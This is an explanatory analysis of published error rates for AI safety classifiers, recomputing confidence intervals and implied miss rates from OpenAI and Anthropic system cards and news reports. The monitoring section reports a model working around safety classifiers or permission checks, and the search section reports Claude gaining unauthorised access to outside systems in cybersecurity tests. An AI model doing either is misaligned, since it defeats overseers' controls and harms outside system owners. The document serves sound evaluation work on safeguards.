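OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) does give counts. OpenAI wrote prompts intended to produce images that break its rules, then had an AI grader judge each image ten times and used the consensus as the reference label. It tested the standard mode and a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons before producing an image. One safety layer checks prompts and another checks images:

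| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image layer | 598 | 357 |
| Caught only by the prompt layer | 60 | 49 |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Combined recall | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Safe or caught, as a share of all images | 99.1% | 99.2% |

OpenAI gives no intervals, but its counts are enough to calculate them. The 95% Wilson interval for combined recall is 94.3% to 97.3% in standard mode and 84.2% to 90.2% in thinking mode. The second interval is too narrow because OpenAI ran the same prompts repeatedly to collect enough violating images, and images from the same prompt are related. If each prompt contributed two violating images, with a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the interval would be about 83% to 91%.

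The last two rows show why the choice of error rate matters. In both modes, about 99% of images were safe or caught, but the safeguards missed 3.9% of violating images in standard mode and 12.5% in thinking mode. Thinking mode produced fewer violating images, which offset its weaker filtering. The 99% figure is therefore useful for assessing the whole product, but the miss rates are more useful for assessing the classifiers.

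The ten judgements per image reduce random variation in the grader's answers but do not correct mistakes the grader makes every time. If the safety layers share the grader's blind spots, true recall is lower than the published figure. There is some sign that the two layers share blind spots with each other. If their misses in standard mode had been independent, about 20 violating images would have passed both layers, not 27.

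In the same card, OpenAI describes a set of 772 images for testing its safeguard against biological risks, but states only that recall and precision were comparable to those of its text systems. With that many images, a recall of 95% would have a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the sample was large enough to give a useful figure.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports how often adversarial prompts led to an unsafe image that the safeguards would have let through. The rate was 1.09% for one new model and 1.41% for the other, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. OpenAI used a paired test on the same prompts and found that none of these differences was statistically significant. OpenAI also warns that its automated labels may contain errors and that the number of prompts varies between policy areas.

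These rates are shares of all prompts, most of which led to safe images. Dividing the unsafe images shown by all unsafe results, whether blocked or shown, gives an approximate miss rate:

| Model | Blocked | Unsafe image shown | Implied miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 21.9% | 1.09% | 4.7% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 19.2% | 1.41% | 6.8% |
| Images 2.0 | 23.1% | 1.64% | 6.6% |

If some of the blocked prompts would have produced harmless images, the true miss rates are higher. The implied rate for Images 2.0 is well above the 3.9% that OpenAI had published for its standard mode. The prompts, the grader or the safeguards may have changed between the two tests, so the miss rates from the two cards are not directly comparable.

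Miss rates differ widely between policy areas, which the average doesn't show. For Sunburst, the implied miss rate is about 0.6% for sexual content and 22% for the category that covers violent and nonviolent wrongdoing. The 22% estimate may rest on few cases. The published percentages are consistent with as few as 245 prompts, which would mean 7 misses among 32 unsafe results and a 95% interval of 11% to 39%. For extremism, the published rate of unsafe images shown is 0.00%, but there could have been as few as six unsafe results, all blocked. The zero-failure formula would then give an upper bound of 39% on the miss rate.

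Anthropic's 2025 classifier for nuclear-weapons questions raises the same issue. Anthropic reported that it detected 94.8% of harmful queries in testing, with no false positives. How much this supports depends on the number of queries of each type:

| Queries of each type | 95% interval for detection | Upper limit on the false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 89% to 98% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 93% to 96% | 0.3% |

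At a prevalence of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 3% would make about 97% of flags wrong. Even at the limit of 0.3%, about three-quarters could be wrong. A test with no false positives therefore shows that a classifier will rarely flag innocent users only if the test included many thousands of harmless queries that resemble what users ask.

### How often a model breaks policy

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's outputs would respect the company's harassment policy, which leaves 466 violations per million outputs. To produce this estimate before release, OpenAI took deidentified conversations broadly representative of recent use of GPT-5.2 Thinking, had GPT-5.4 write a new final response to each, and labelled the responses automatically.

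This rate measures how common violations by the main model are before any classifier acts. It helps show how much harm there is for a classifier to catch, but not how much the classifier misses. If a classifier caught 90% of those violations, about 47 per million would reach users, and if it caught half, 233 would. OpenAI expects the rate in production to be lower than its estimate because other safeguards also operate there.

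An estimate like this cannot be nearly as precise as its four decimal places imply. To be 95% confident of the last digit, OpenAI would need to label about 7 billion outputs. With 100,000 labelled outputs, sampling error alone would give a range of about 0.033% to 0.060%, and a million would narrow it to about 0.042% to 0.051%.

Sampling error is probably not the largest problem. Under the earlier correction for label errors, an apparent rate of 0.0466% could correspond to a true rate of 0.021% if the grader wrongly labelled 3 in 10,000 harmless outputs. Traffic also changes after release. An error as large as the average in Williams and colleagues' forecasts (a factor of 1.75) would put the true rate at about 0.027% or 0.082%.

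OpenAI lists several of these weaknesses, including changes in traffic and the difficulty of recreating production conditions. It uses the estimates mainly to check for large increases in bad behaviour before a release, and they are much better suited to that than to stating an exact rate. A doubling of the rate might be visible even if the estimated rates were wrong, provided the grader made the same mistakes on both models.

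Error rates based on monitoring leave out any cases the monitoring missed. During internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. If the monitoring caught half of all such cases, the true rate could be up to 0.02%, and if it caught a tenth, up to 0.1%.

### Precision and ranking quality

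OpenAI released an image classifier for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) on 16 November 2026, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a model card for it. El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil* reports that in a test on production images, human reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's flags as previously unknown CSAM. This precision figure has a stronger basis than most of the other figures here because it comes from real traffic and human review. But it covers only flagged images, so it doesn't measure how much CSAM the classifier misses.

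OpenAI also compared the classifier with its existing tool. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports that the new classifier could reduce the number of images for review by 48% while finding roughly the same number of abusive images. It also reports that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. The second result follows almost entirely from the first, because finding the same number of abusive images among 52% as many flags multiplies precision by 1 / 0.52, or about 1.9.

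IT之家's *OpenAI 推出儿童性虐待内容检测工具，加强儿童网络安全防护* instead describes the 48% as a reduction in wrongly flagged images. Under that description, precision that ended at 72% would have started at about 57%, not 37%, and so would not have doubled. The figures therefore fit a reduction in all flags.

A tool that finds as many abusive images as the old one can still have a high miss rate. If each tool found 374 abusive images, its miss rate would be 6.5% with 400 such images in total and 91% with 4,000. The two tools may also have found different images.

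IT之家 also reports that in tests by the company invideo AI, one in four flagged cases ended in a ban. This does not contradict the 72%, because invideo AI has different users and a ban is a decision about an account. But it shows why a customer should measure precision on its own traffic before relying on OpenAI's figure.

For its general moderation model, OpenAI reports only how well the scores rank content. *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives each category's area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall and equals 1 for a perfect ranking. The results range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. The measure depends on how common each category is in the test data, since a random ranking would score about the category's prevalence. Threatening harassment may therefore be harder to detect,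 or just rarer in the test set.

A customer cannot use these numbers to choose a threshold or to treat a score of 0.3 as a 30% chance of harm, because OpenAI's document includes no calibration curve and no error rate at any threshold. OpenAI trained and tested the model on both production and public data, but the published results come only from public data. They also date from the model's release in September 2024, although OpenAI published the document in June 2026.

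### Searches of past conversations

Anthropic found that its biological-weapons filters had been off for 133 million contractor chats. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every human message for misuse, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

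Reading all 62 leaves no sampling error for that group. The sample of 30 is weaker evidence about the red-teaming transcripts, since up to about 35 of the 378 could have contained something concerning. The larger uncertainty is how many harmful chats Sonnet 5 failed to flag. Anthropic could partly estimate this from the red-teaming exercises, because it knows those testers were trying to obtain harmful content. The share of their successful attempts that Sonnet 5 flagged would measure its sensitivity, at least to attempts of that kind.

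A search can also miss harm because it leaves out relevant transcripts. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and identified three cases of unauthorised access to outside systems. The automated search that chose the transcripts had missed a set that also came from tests with internet access. Anthropic discovered that set in August 2026, while preparing transcripts for the evaluation organisation METR, and found a fourth incident in it. Even a perfect detector would have missed this incident in the first scan, and an error rate measured on the scanned transcripts would not have counted the miss.

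### Missing calibration results and intervals

OpenAI's two image cards and its moderation document do not report calibration, a miss rate in production or a confidence interval, and neither does Anthropic's announcement of its biology update. The closest information they give is the counts for Images 2.0, which let readers calculate intervals, and the significance tests for Images 2.5. Intervals are feasible even for very large services. Xu and colleagues published them for the prevalence of unwanted content at Pinterest, though not for a classifier's miss rate.

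According to Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic itself advises developers to go further by validating AI graders against human experts, reporting statistical uncertainty and documenting each test's setup so that others can reproduce it.

None of those four documents gives a reason for omitting a production miss rate. OpenAI explains that its image tests use prompts designed to cause violations, so their results do not represent ordinary use. That is a good reason not to treat those results as production rates, but it does not explain why the document omits a separate production rate.

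Likely reasons for not publishing error rates include privacy and the cost of a direct estimate, which can take hundreds of thousands of labels. Developers may also worry that detailed miss rates would show attackers where a classifier is weakest. That concern is reasonable for narrow categories of severe harm but weaker for a single overall rate, and OpenAI already publishes results by policy area for its image models. Even a developer with good reasons to withhold the rate could state the period it covers, the type of reference label and the number of harmful cases used to calculate it.

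| Figure | Population | Reference label | Sample size | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues: 0.05% flagged | Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, December 2025 | None | One month of traffic | A false-positive rate of at most about 0.05% | Any miss rate |
| Anthropic: 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Fable 5 use across Anthropic's products | None | Not given | Fewer interruptions for users | An unchanged miss rate |
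| Business Today: 78% found, 94% for high priority, 1% false positives | Fable 5 conversations | A costlier classifier | Not given | Agreement between two systems | Recall of all harm |
| OpenAI, Images 2.0: recall of 96.1% and 87.5% | Images from adversarial prompts | Consensus of ten AI judgements | 685 and 464 violating images | Recall on this test, with intervals | Recall on users' images |
| OpenAI, Images 2.5: unsafe images shown for 1.09% and 1.41% of prompts | A fixed set of adversarial prompts | Automated labels | Not given | No significant difference from Images 2.0 | A production miss rate |
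| OpenAI, GPT-5.4: 99.9534% respect the harassment policy | GPT-5.2 conversations with new final responses | Automated labels | Not given with the estimate | A rough rate for the model alone, and a check for large increases | A classifier's miss rate, or four-decimal precision |
| OpenAI, moderation model: ranking quality of 0.637 to 0.950 | Public text data, tested in 2024 | Labels in the test data | Not given | Ranking within each category | Calibrated scores or error rates |
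| El Observador: 72% of CSAM flags confirmed | Flagged production images | Human reviewers | Not given | Precision on that traffic | The share of abusive images missed |
| The Next Web: no clear misuse in 92 transcripts | Contractor chats without filters | Anthropic staff | 62 transcripts, plus 30 from red-teaming | No clear misuse in the transcripts read | No misuse in the 133 million chats |
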